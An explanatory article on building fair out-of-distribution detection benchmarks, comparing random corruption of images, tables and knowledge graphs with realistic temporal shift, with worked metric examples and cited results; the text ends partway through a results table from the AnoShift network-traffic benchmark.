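# How to build fair out-of-distribution detection benchmarks: random corruption versus realistic temporal shift

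## What is an out-of-distribution detection benchmark made of?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the distribution that the training data represent are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal will also assign a photograph of a car to one of the ten, often with high confidence, because it has no other possible outputs. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and gives each input a score, which is higher when the input is more likely to be OOD. If the score is above some threshold, the system can withhold its answer, hand the case to a person or collect more information. Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection are closely related problems, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution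 Detection* (2021) places all of them in one framework.

The COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed the patient population in American hospitals, which is the kind of shift a detector should catch. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that 9% of patients set off an alert on a given day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, and 21% did three weeks after it. The daily total rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct, and part of the rise may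 have been justified, because the patients who remained after hospitals cancelled elective surgery were sicker on average.

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe a sepsis predictor with a built-in check for unfamiliar patients, which they report no existing predictor had. The program compares each new record with stored examples and marks the case "indeterminate" when the match is poor. It marked about 20% of the time windows from non-septic patients and 8% of those from septic patients this way. The latest test data end in February 2020, so the results cannot show how the check would have performed on COVID-19 patients.

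### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of such tests for image classifiers. One of them, which has all the usual parts, starts from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Part | What it does | In the CIFAR-10 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fixes what counts as familiar | 50,000 photographs of aeroplanes, birds, trucks and so on |
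| ID test data | Supplies new items that the detector should let through | 9,000 further CIFAR-10 photographs |
| OOD test data | Supplies items that the detector should flag | Photographs from six other collections |
| Label rule | Decides which test items are ID and which are OOD | An image is OOD if its true class is not one of the ten |
| Metric | Turns the detector's scores into one number | AUROC and FPR@95, among others |
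| Tuning rules | Limit the data that developers may use to adjust a detector | 1,000 ID photographs, plus 1,000 OOD photographs from classes that the OOD test data lack |

The label rule needs the most care. Zhang and colleagues offer a formal definition, by which a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the reference distribution has practically none. This is strict. If next year's data mostly look like this year's, with some novelties mixed in, the two distributions overlap, so next year's data as a whole are not OOD. The definition is also impossible to check for a single photograph, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. A benchmark therefore needs a substitute that a person or a program can apply to each item, such as the list of ten classes. Even a class list takes work to apply. The CIFAR-10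 benchmark excludes 1,203 images from one OOD collection and 1,305 from another because their content overlaps with the ID classes. If those images had stayed in, a detector would have been penalized for correctly accepting them.

Tuning rules exist because many detectors have adjustable settings, and some train on sample outliers. Several earlier papers chose their settings on the same OOD items they later used for testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD training images shared classes with the OOD test images, so a detector could learn what the test outliers looked like. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) traces much of the success of Outlier Exposure, a well-known method that trains on auxiliary outliers, to this kind of overlap. The method nearly saturated the small standard benchmarks but did poorly on a larger one,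 for which representative outliers were hard to find.

### Kinds of shift

Inputs can depart from the training data in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes between training and test, but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. A blurry photograph of a dog is an example, since it still shows a dog. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews that then receives book reviews, where the words of praise are much the same but the surrounding words differ. Semantic shift means new classes or new meanings. An apple is a semantic shift for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no class for fruit, and so is a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system.

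Benchmarks disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues label the blurry dog ID because the classifier should still recognise it, while *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* labels the book reviews OOD. A detector that reacts strongly to changes of style will therefore lose points under the first rule and gain them under the second. The right response also depends on what has shifted. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that an operator might clean up a noisy input, discard it, or retrain the model.

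The sepsis case shows why this choice matters. The program has two possible answers, sepsis or no sepsis, and one of them is true of every COVID-19 patient, so no new class has appeared. A rule based on classes alone would label all patients from April 2020 as ID, and a detector that raised no alarm would pass.

Another distinction is between near-OOD items, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD items, which plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, photographs of bottles and apples are near-OOD, and handwritten digits or close-ups of surface textures are far-OOD. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) give text examples in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* If the ID data are customers' requests to transfer money, a question about an account balance is near-OOD. If the ID data are sentences that express a positive or negative opinion, "Who was the first American in space?"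 is far-OOD. Liu, Zhan and colleagues also tested LLaMA language models of four sizes. Without further training, all four detected far-OOD items almost perfectly, but only the largest was satisfactory on near-OOD items.

The line between near and far OOD data is partly a convention. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 very diverse classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the OOD collections by how badly existing detectors performed on them and called the harder ones near. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which describes a library for building text classifiers, grades its OOD texts in four steps from close to very far, and the very far ones are computer-generated gibberish.

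### Knowledge graphs

Some benchmarks use neither images nor sentences but knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Five triples make a small one:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Marie Curie, field, physics)
- (Pierre Curie, field, physics)
- (Warsaw, capital of, Poland)
- (Paris, capital of, France)

The usual task is to complete a query such as (Warsaw, capital of, ?). An embedding model does this by learning a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for every entity and every relation, and by computing a score from the three vectors in a triple. DistMult, one of the simplest such models, multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products:

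score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

Suppose training has produced the vectors (1, 2) for Warsaw, (0.5, 1) for "capital of", (2, 1) for Poland and (−1, 1) for France. Poland then scores 1 × 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3 as the answer, and France scores 1 × 0.5 × (−1) + 2 × 1 × 1 = 1.5, so the model ranks Poland higher. It does this by measuring how well the three vectors fit together, without looking up the fact. Real vectors are much longer, and training typically adjusts them until recorded triples score higher than copies with a different head or tail entity.

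A detector can do that lookup instead. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (Lee, 2025) counts how often each entity appears in the training triples as the head of a given relation, and separately how often it appears as the tail. Each count is the entity's support in that role. In the five triples above, "physics" has a support of 2 as the tail of "field", and Paris has a support of 0 as the tail of "born in".

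In the new triple (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris), both entities are in the graph, but neither has appeared with "born in". An entity that is otherwise well represented in the graph is in a novel context when it appears with a relation for the first time. In (Irène Curie, born in, Paris), the head is an unseen entity, which is absent from the training data, so the model has no trained vector for it. A rare entity, by contrast, appears in the training data a few times. Both new triples are true. As Lee points out, absence from an incomplete graph does not establish that a statement is false, so benchmark makers have to decide whether a detector should find the false triples, the unsupported ones or the new ones.

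### How detectors produce a score

Most detectors belong to one of a few families:

- Confidence detectors use the model's own output. The simplest takes the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class, the maximum softmax probability, and treats a low value as a warning; energy scores combine the raw outputs for all the classes before the model turns them into probabilities.
- Ensembles compare several separately trained models, and dropout methods run one model several times with random parts of it switched off; in both cases disagreement among the answers raises the score.
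- Distance detectors measure how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training items.
- Density models estimate how probable the input itself is, for example by the probability that a language model gives to a sentence.
- Support look-up checks the training data for earlier appearances of the same entity with the same relation.

Score-based detectors rely on the model's confidence in a fact, and support-based detectors rely on the look-up.

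### Two metrics, worked by hand

Suppose a detector gives three ID items the scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and three OOD items the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD item scores above a random ID item, with a tie counting half. Each cell below represents one of the nine pairs and holds 1 if the OOD item scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

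| | ID 0.1 | ID 0.4 | ID 0.6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD 0.4 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1.5 |
| OOD 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OOD 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector that gives every item the same score also gets 0.5, because all nine pairs are ties. How ties are scored matters most for support look-up, because thousands of triples in a real graph can share a count of zero.

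FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positive class. If OOD is the positive class, the detector has to catch all three OOD items, because two would be only 67%. The threshold must therefore drop to 0.4, where the detector also flags the ID items that score 0.4 and 0.6. Two of the three ID items are false alarms, so FPR@95 is 67%.

Zhang and colleagues use this convention, as does *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*. Liu and colleagues take ID as the positive class, and so does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN. Under their convention, the system must accept 95% of the ID items. Here that means all three, so it accepts everything that scores 0.6 or less. It wrongly accepts one OOD item, the one at 0.4, so FPR@95 is 33%, half the earlier figure,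 even though the detector and its scores are the same. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and changing the sign of the scores doesn't affect which pairs are ranked correctly.

### From paired datasets to standard suites

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the pattern for later tests. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" and reused existing datasets because earlier work on deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data. They trained each classifier on one collection and took OOD items from an unrelated one. For example, they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes and a handwritten-digit classifier on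 printed letters. They also tested the classifiers on random noise. With the maximum softmax probability as the detector, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on scenes and 0.97 on noise. The order reversed for CIFAR-100, a sister collection with 100 classes, where the AUROC was 0.91 on scenes and 0.88 on noise. Later authors chose their own pairings, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent choice of datasets when they surveyed more than 100 papers. Some popular OOD sets contained visible image artefacts that made detection trivial. OpenOOD, first released in 2022, addressed these problems with fixed datasets and shared code. Its version 1.5 covers about 40 methods, none of which performs best on every benchmark. A standard suite makes results comparable, but its designers still have to justify whether they take OOD items from an unrelated collection, from random corruption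 of ordinary data, or from data that arrive after training ends.

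## What does a random corruption test, and what does it miss?

A random corruption test creates OOD items by randomly altering ordinary ones, so it needs no second dataset. Untouched items are usually labeled ID and altered items OOD. How the items are altered depends on the kind of data.

### How to make a corruption

To build a random corruption test for a knowledge graph, a program takes a recorded triple such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland) and replaces the head or tail with an entity drawn uniformly at random from all entities. If the graph already contains the resulting triple, the program usually draws again. Researchers call the altered triples negatives. Embedding models typically train on such negatives too, so the test repeats the training task and favours detectors that rely on the model's score.

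Most image tests use a set of 15 common corruptions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities, so one photograph yields 75 corrupted versions. To add Gaussian noise, for example, the program draws a random number from a bell curve for every pixel and adds it to the pixel's value, using a wider curve for higher severities.

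In a table, the program changes the values in a column. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) multiplied one measurement in the records of intensive-care patients by 10, 100 or 1,000. A heart rate of 80 beats per minute would become 800, 8,000 or 80,000. The change is easier to detect in some measurements than in others, so they repeated each test 100 times with different measurements and averaged the results. A subtler method is to shuffle the values of one column at random among the rows. Each value is still plausible on its own, but a three-year-old may end up with the weight of an adult, which a detector can notice only by looking at age and weight together.

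A random corruption test can alter the links between a graph's nodes or the features, which are the numbers that describe each node. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of corruption in *Evidential Spectrum-Aware Contrastive Learning for OOD Detection in Dynamic Graphs*. Structure manipulation replaces the real graph with one generated by a stochastic block model, which sorts nodes into groups and links any two with a probability that depends on their groups. Feature interpolation mixes nodes' features at random. For example, an equal mix of the features (2, 0) and (4, 6) is (3, 3).

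These graph corruptions were hard to detect. With interpolated features, the maximum softmax probability did worse than guessing on five of six graphs. EviSEC, the detector Sun and colleagues propose, had the best AUROC on all six, between 0.71 and 0.97. Part of its lead may come from its training on artificially altered graphs. When Sun and colleagues removed that part of the training, its AUROC under structure manipulation fell by 3 to 7 points.

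All six graphs change over time, but every OOD item in this test is artificial. The recipes come from *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which treated synthetic and temporal shifts as separate tests.

### Why most random tails are easy to spot

The five-triple graph about the Curies has seven entities, so (Warsaw, capital of, Poland) has six possible replacement tails:

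| New tail | Resulting triple | Knowledge needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | (Warsaw, capital of, Marie Curie) | People do not have capitals |
| Pierre Curie | (Warsaw, capital of, Pierre Curie) | People do not have capitals |
| physics | (Warsaw, capital of, physics) | Sciences do not have capitals |
| Warsaw | (Warsaw, capital of, Warsaw) | A city is not its own capital |
| Paris | (Warsaw, capital of, Paris) | A city is not the capital of another city |
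| France | (Warsaw, capital of, France) | The capital of France is Paris |

Only the last triple tests knowledge of geography. A detector can reject the other five if it has learned what kind of entity follows "capital of". Support look-up rejects them without any learning, because none of their tails has appeared with that relation before.

The share of absurd triples grows with the size of the graph. The medium-sized knowledge graph in *CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020), built from Wikidata, has 17,050 entities. If 200 of these were countries, only about one random tail in 85 would be a country, and most of the others would give triples as absurd as (France, president, Eiffel Tower). On this graph, five embedding models distinguished recorded triples from random negatives with 98 to 99% accuracy. Safavi and Koutra conclude that the task is nearly solved for random negatives, and suggest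 that such scores may have led researchers to believe it was nearly solved altogether.

### When a random tail is true

The opposite fault, labeling a true triple OOD, is rarer and harder to see. Suppose the graph also contains the entity "chemistry", and the program turns (Marie Curie, field, physics) into (Marie Curie, field, chemistry). The new triple is true, since Curie won a Nobel Prize in both sciences. If it hasn't been recorded, the program has no way to detect this and labels the triple OOD. Safavi and Koutra use the standard term "open-world assumption" for the principle that an unrecorded triple may still be true.

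A simple calculation shows the cost. Let ε be the share of negatives that are in fact true, and take a detector that judges truth perfectly. It ranks every false negative above every recorded triple. It cannot tell the true negatives from recorded triples, so those comparisons come out as ties or coin flips. Its AUROC is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × ½ = 1 − ε/2

If 10% of the negatives are actually true, a perfect judge of truth scores only 0.95. A detector that had only memorised which facts the graph contains could score higher.

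Uniform sampling keeps ε small because most of the triples it produces are absurd. A benchmark maker who chooses more plausible tails to make the test harder will also pick up more true triples that were never recorded, so harder negatives need checking.

### Type constraints and hard negatives

The easiest improvement is a type constraint, which restricts the new tail to entities of the same type as the old one. In the small graph above, France would then be the only possible replacement for Poland. Support look-up cannot flag (Warsaw, capital of, France) as corrupted, because Warsaw has already appeared as the head of "capital of" and France as its tail, so the detector needs information about this particular pair.

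Safavi and Koutra went further and made what they call hard negatives. They asked each of their five trained models to predict tails, and kept a prediction as a candidate if it met three conditions:

- its type matched that of the true tail;
- the model ranked it among its ten best answers;
- the graph did not contain the resulting triple.

Safavi and Koutra then labelled every candidate for the small and medium graphs true or false by hand, and drew the negatives at random from the false ones. The negatives include (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor) and (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO). The second is false because the Vatican is a UNESCO World Heritage Site but not a member state. Two other people judged 100 random candidates and agreed with the original labels 89.5% of the time on average. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had called the triple true and the other judge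 false. They were thus cautious about declaring a triple false, which makes true triples less likely to end up among the negatives, although some errors must remain.

The table gives percentage accuracies on the medium graph for a test with equal numbers of recorded triples and negatives. The middle column uses tails drawn in proportion to how often they occur as tails anywhere in the graph.

| Model | Uniform random tails | Tails drawn by frequency | Hard negatives |
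|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 97.7 | 92.1 | 81.8 |
| TransE | 98.6 | 93.2 | 79.7 |
| ComplEx | 98.4 | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| ConvE | 97.9 | 93.4 | 82.6 |
| TuckER | 97.7 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

On the small and medium graphs, accuracy was 13 to 19 points lower with hard negatives than with uniform ones. TransE went from the best of the five models on uniform negatives to the worst on hard ones. The medium test has more than 20,000 triples, so the random choice of test items would change accuracy by only about 0.3 points. That is too little to explain TransE's deficit of 2 to 3 points, though a second training run might change the deficit.

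The size of the fall is partly due to using the five models' own confident mistakes as negatives, since those models were bound to do badly on them. A different kind of detector, which makes different mistakes, might do better on the same triples. The results are strong evidence that random negatives overstate how well these models distinguish true triples from false ones, but weaker evidence about how the models would compare with other methods.

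Safavi and Koutra built their test sets so that every entity and relation in them also occurs in the training data. Hard negatives, like random ones, recombine known entities, so neither kind could include a true triple with an unseen entity, such as (Irène Curie, born in, Paris).

### Is a blurred dog out of distribution?

With photographs, the dispute is over how to label images like the blurred dog. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus among test makers, who either left such images out or counted them as OOD. Yang and colleagues objected that counting them as OOD contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. Their alternative, full-spectrum detection, counts them as ID. Zhang and colleagues adopted it for two of the OpenOOD benchmarks, which add altered photographs to the ID side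 and leave the OOD side unchanged.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes another rule, failure detection, which counts an altered photograph as ID only if the classifier still labels it correctly. This is meant to avoid penalizing a detector for rejecting an image that the classifier would have mislabeled.

A small example shows how much the result depends on the rule. Suppose a detector gives two sharp images of dogs scores of 0.1 and 0.2, two blurred images of dogs 0.6 and 0.7, and two images of apples, which belong to no known class, 0.5 and 0.9. The classifier correctly classifies every dog image except the blurred one that scores 0.7.

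| Rule for the blurred dogs | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Count them as OOD | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Count them as ID (full-spectrum) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Count them as ID if classified correctly | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.89 |

The detector is perfect under two of the rules and mediocre under another. This pattern is probably common, since *ImageNet-OOD* reports that all the detectors it examined react to corrupted photographs.

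There is a case for flagging a blurred photo of a dog, because a sudden run of blurred images may mean that the camera lens is dirty, and an operator would want to know. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats such changes as something to detect and defines them mathematically. A filter splits each image into low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes, and high frequencies, which carry the fine detail. Under covariate shift, the distribution of broad shapes stays the same, but the detail that goes with a given shape changes. Under semantic shift, the shapes change, but the relation between shape and detail stays the same. Blur fits the definition of covariate shift well, but a uniform change in brightness does not, because it alters only the lowest frequency. Taken literally, the definition would class an overexposed photo of a dog as semantic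 shift.

Which rule to use depends on what the detector is for. Full-spectrum labels suit a system that must notice new kinds of object in any weather. Failure detection is closest to the harm most operators want to prevent, but its labels depend on the classifier, so two teams with different classifiers are scored against different labels.

Some newer benchmarks avoid part of the dispute by changing both the ID and the OOD images. *ImageNet-FS-X*, from *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), matches the changes in appearance in the OOD photographs to those in the ID photographs. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same 15 corruptions to both at the highest severity. They argue that this is realistic for a self-driving car, since fog covers familiar and unfamiliar vehicles alike.

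The advantage of corrupting both sides equally is easiest to see with a detector that responds only to blur. If all the OOD items are blurred photographs of known classes and all the ID items are sharp, its AUROC is 1. In a full-spectrum test where half of the ID photographs and none of the OOD photographs are blurred, its AUROC is 0.25. If the same share of both sides is blurred, its AUROC is 0.5, which is the right score for a detector that responds to nothing but blur. Lee and colleagues found that detectors which rely on stored statistics of the training data dropped to about 0.5 on ImageNet under matched corruption, apparently because they had depended on the test photographs looking as clean as the training photographs.

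### Scoring the loss

If a change preserves meaning, a good detector's results should not suffer from it. Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned this idea into a metric, the Generalizability Score:

score = AUROC with altered ID items added − AUROC on the original test

A score of zero means the alterations did not change the detector's performance, and a negative score shows how much it fell. (One sentence in the paper reverses the subtraction, but the equation and the tables use this order.) Khazaie and colleagues treated one class at a time as familiar and all the others as OOD. They altered the familiar photographs with 19 corruptions (the usual 15 plus four more) and, separately, with rotations, flips, crops and colour changes.

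The detectors measured how far a photograph was from the nearest familiar training photograph, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, two such networks scored almost the same on the original test, with an average AUROC of 0.902 for ResNet50 and 0.895 for the larger ResNet152. With corruptions added, they fell to 0.825 and 0.705, a gap of 12 points that the original test did not show.

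In another experiment, rotating photographs of aeroplanes by 90 degrees lowered the AUROC of the detector CSI from 0.90 to 0.52. This is expected, because CSI learns by treating transformed training images as outliers. Whether the drop is a fault depends on the application. A rotated screw is still a good screw, as Khazaie and colleagues point out, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so someone has to judge which changes preserve meaning in each domain.

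The Generalizability Score is misleading without the two AUROCs it compares. Khazaie and colleagues also tried rescaling each photograph's feature vector to length 1. For ResNet50, this correction raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.950 on the original test and from 0.825 to 0.841 on the corrupted test, yet the Generalizability Score worsened from −0.077 to −0.109. A useless detector that gives every image the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5 on both tests and so a perfect Generalizability Score of zero.

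### Where random corruption is the right tool

Some real errors look just like random corruptions. A clerk who drops a decimal point multiplies a measurement by 10 or 100, the alteration Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested. An editor who picks the wrong entry from a list puts an unrelated entity into a triple. For hospital staff or database maintainers who want to catch such errors, random corruption is a very realistic test.

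Corruption also takes little human effort and is easy to repeat. Khazaie and colleagues ran a program to make 950,000 corrupted images from the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Anyone with the code and the same random seed can make them again. By contrast, Safavi and Koutra had to read their candidates one by one, and they released no hard negatives for their largest graph.

A mild corruption leaves a photograph's class label exact, because the program starts from an image whose class is known. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, value such datasets as a controlled environment for this reason. An experimenter can also increase the severity of one kind of corruption step by step, holding everything else fixed, to see where a detector starts to fail. This is not possible with data from a later year, because many things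 change at once.

However, a detector that catches a heart rate of 8,000 may still fail to detect unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary records and flags those it reconstructs badly. When the OOD patients came from a different database, its AUROC was 0.97 in one direction and 1.00 in the other. When the ID patients were those over 70 and the OOD patients were younger people from the same database, its AUROC was 0.50 and 0.57. The age cutoff may explain part of that failure, since a patient of 69 differs little from one of 71.

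### Do results on corruptions carry over to natural shifts?

Mukhoti and colleagues used image generators to make two kinds of artificial test images. "Shifted" images look different from the training data but keep their class, while "Near OoD" images look similar but belong to no known class. Models that did better on these artificial sets also did better on conventional benchmarks, and the researchers suggest that a separate OOD dataset might be unnecessary. But the conventional benchmarks mostly paired unrelated datasets, a practice they call arbitrary and saturated, so the result doesn't show that the artificial sets predict performance on data from a later time.

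*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison on a related task: predicting a trained classifier's accuracy on shifted data without the correct labels. It tested 10 prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it ranked the models by predicted and by actual accuracy, and counted a method as effective if the rank correlation exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings.

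Their headline finding is that most methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The full results are less tidy:

| Dataset | Shift | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 2 |
| NICO++ | Image background | 9 |
| CINIC-10 | Data collection | 4 |
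| iWildCam | Camera location | 0 |
| CelebA | Demographics | 0 |

On average, 6 of 10 methods were effective on the four corruption datasets, compared with 3.2 on the other 25 datasets. This difference comes largely from the two CIFAR collections. The figures for ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C are low partly because Yu and colleagues used only the highest severity there, and in a separate analysis one of the better methods became less reliable as severity rose.

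NICO++ is the most interesting exception because its shifts are natural, yet nearly every method works on them. Yu and colleagues suggest that its images change in appearance while the relation between image and label stays much the same, a property that corruptions have by design. If so, a method that succeeds on corruptions may also succeed on natural shifts that preserve this relation, but fail on shifts that change it. Two of the 29 datasets involve time. Of the 10 methods, 3 were effective on frames from continuous videos, and 4 were effective on satellite images from different times and regions.

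## What changes when the test data come from a later time?

Temporal shift, the difference between training data and later data, is a mixture of changes, and a detector may find some and miss others. Much of the later data is usually no different from the training data.

### Six facts from early 2015

Suppose a knowledge graph records political news as dated triples, and its training data end with December 2014. The table sorts six later facts by what is new about them. The events are real, but the training counts are only illustrative. (The Eurogroup is the meeting of finance ministers from countries that use the euro, and Jeroen Dijsselbloem was its president.)

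| Date in 2015 | Later fact | What the training data contain | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | (Lithuania, currency, euro) | Lithuania with the litas, and 18 other countries with the euro | The fact has changed |
| 11 January | (Angela Merkel, meets, François Hollande) | The same triple 25 times | Nothing |
| 26 January | (Alexis Tsipras, prime minister of, Greece) | Tsipras 60 times, never with "prime minister of" | Novel context |
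| 27 January | (Yanis Varoufakis, finance minister of, Greece) | No mention of Varoufakis | Unseen entity |
| 30 January | (Jeroen Dijsselbloem, visits, Greece) | Dijsselbloem twice, both times as a visitor | Rare entity |
| 11 February | (Greece, negotiates with, Eurogroup) | The same triple about once a month | Frequency: eight times in February |

The groups can overlap. Tsipras replaced Antonis Samaras in office, so the triple that records Tsipras in office is both a changed fact and a novel context. A change in frequency can't be seen in a single triple, so a detector has to count over several weeks to find it.

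Support look-up flags the facts about Tsipras and Varoufakis. It misses the one about Lithuania because Lithuania has already appeared as a head of the "currency" relation and the euro as a tail. This may be the most harmful miss of the six, since a model trained on 2014 data will probably answer "litas" with confidence. Some benchmarks imitate temporal shift with frequency rules instead of dates. They can reproduce unseen and rare entities, but not changed facts.

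Two of the six facts repeat triples from the model's training data, so they come from a later time but are not OOD. In a real news graph, the share of such repeats could be much larger.

### Three label rules

A test maker who has data from a later period can label it in three ways:

- **The date rule** labels every later item OOD and every test item from the training period ID.
- **The novelty rule** states which kinds of novelty count, such as unseen entities and novel contexts, and labels everything else ID, whatever its date.
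- **The error rule** doesn't label items ID or OOD. It checks whether the detector gives its highest scores to the items that the model gets wrong.

Two simple detectors show the difference. Support look-up gives a score of 1 if either entity has no support in its role, and 0 otherwise. A date reader gives 1 to everything from 2015 and 0 to everything older. For the date rule, the test also includes six facts from 2014 that the model did not train on, all with support. The other two rules use only the six later facts. For the error rule, we assume the model is wrong about Tsipras, Varoufakis and Lithuania.

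| Label rule | Items the detector should flag | AUROC of support look-up | AUROC of the date reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | All six later facts | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Novelty | Tsipras, Varoufakis | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Error | Tsipras, Varoufakis, Lithuania | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The date rule measures how well a detector tells two periods apart. This is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether this month's patients, as a group, differ from last year's. When the rule is used to test detection of single items, later items that look exactly like earlier ones limit the score, because a detector that ignores dates can only rank them at chance. If these items make up a share u of the later data, and the detector ranks all the others perfectly, its AUROC is 1 − u/2. With 80% of later items routine in this way, the best possible score is 0.60. A detector that reads the date scores 1.00 without using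 the model, and any trace of the date in the data, such as a software version number, gives other detectors the same shortcut.

The novelty rule measures whether a detector finds the novelty the test maker intended. Support look-up scores 1.00 in the example because the rule and the detector use the same counts, so the result is circular. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies a full-spectrum version of this rule to photograph collections that change over time, so that only new classes should be rejected.

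The error rule comes closest to what a user needs, since a later item that the model handles correctly does no harm. However, its labels depend on the model, as they do in failure detection for blurred photographs. Some errors also have nothing to do with time, so a detector can score well by flagging items that would have been ambiguous in any year.

Naiknaware and colleagues define temporal shift as a change between periods in the share of a classifier's predictions that fall below a confidence threshold. This definition can miss errors, because a model that kept answering "litas" with the same confidence after that answer became wrong would show no shift.

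### Ten years of network traffic

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known benchmark for anomaly detection over time, uses none of these rules. It keeps the same two labels, attack and normal, throughout the test period and varies only the distance in time from the training data. Its data come from Kyoto-2006+, a record of real network traffic from November 2006 to December 2015. The attacks come from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University, decoy computers that never open a connection themselves. Almost all traffic that reaches them is unsolicited and counts as malicious, so attacks make up 89.5% of the records. The normal traffic comes from a separate server that handles e-mail and DNS requests, which translate website names into numerical addresses. Fourteen features describe each connection, including its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes it sent.

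The benchmark divides the decade as follows:

| Split | Years | Normal records sampled per month |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN | 2006–2010 | 25,000 |
| IID (same period as training) | 2006–2010 | 2,500 |
| NEAR | 2011–2013 | 25,000 |
| FAR | 2014–2015 | 25,000 |

Each year's data keep their original proportion of attacks. Dragoi and colleagues trained eleven detectors without attack labels, training those that involve randomness three times each, and averaged the AUROC over the years in each split.

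| Detector | Basis of the score | IID | NEAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | Sparser surroundings than those of neighbouring records | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | Few random cuts needed to isolate the record | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| LUNAR | Distances to nearest neighbours, weighed by a neural network | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| COPOD | Extreme feature values | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
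| Internal contrastive learning | Poor match between parts of the record | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| ECOD | Extreme feature values | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
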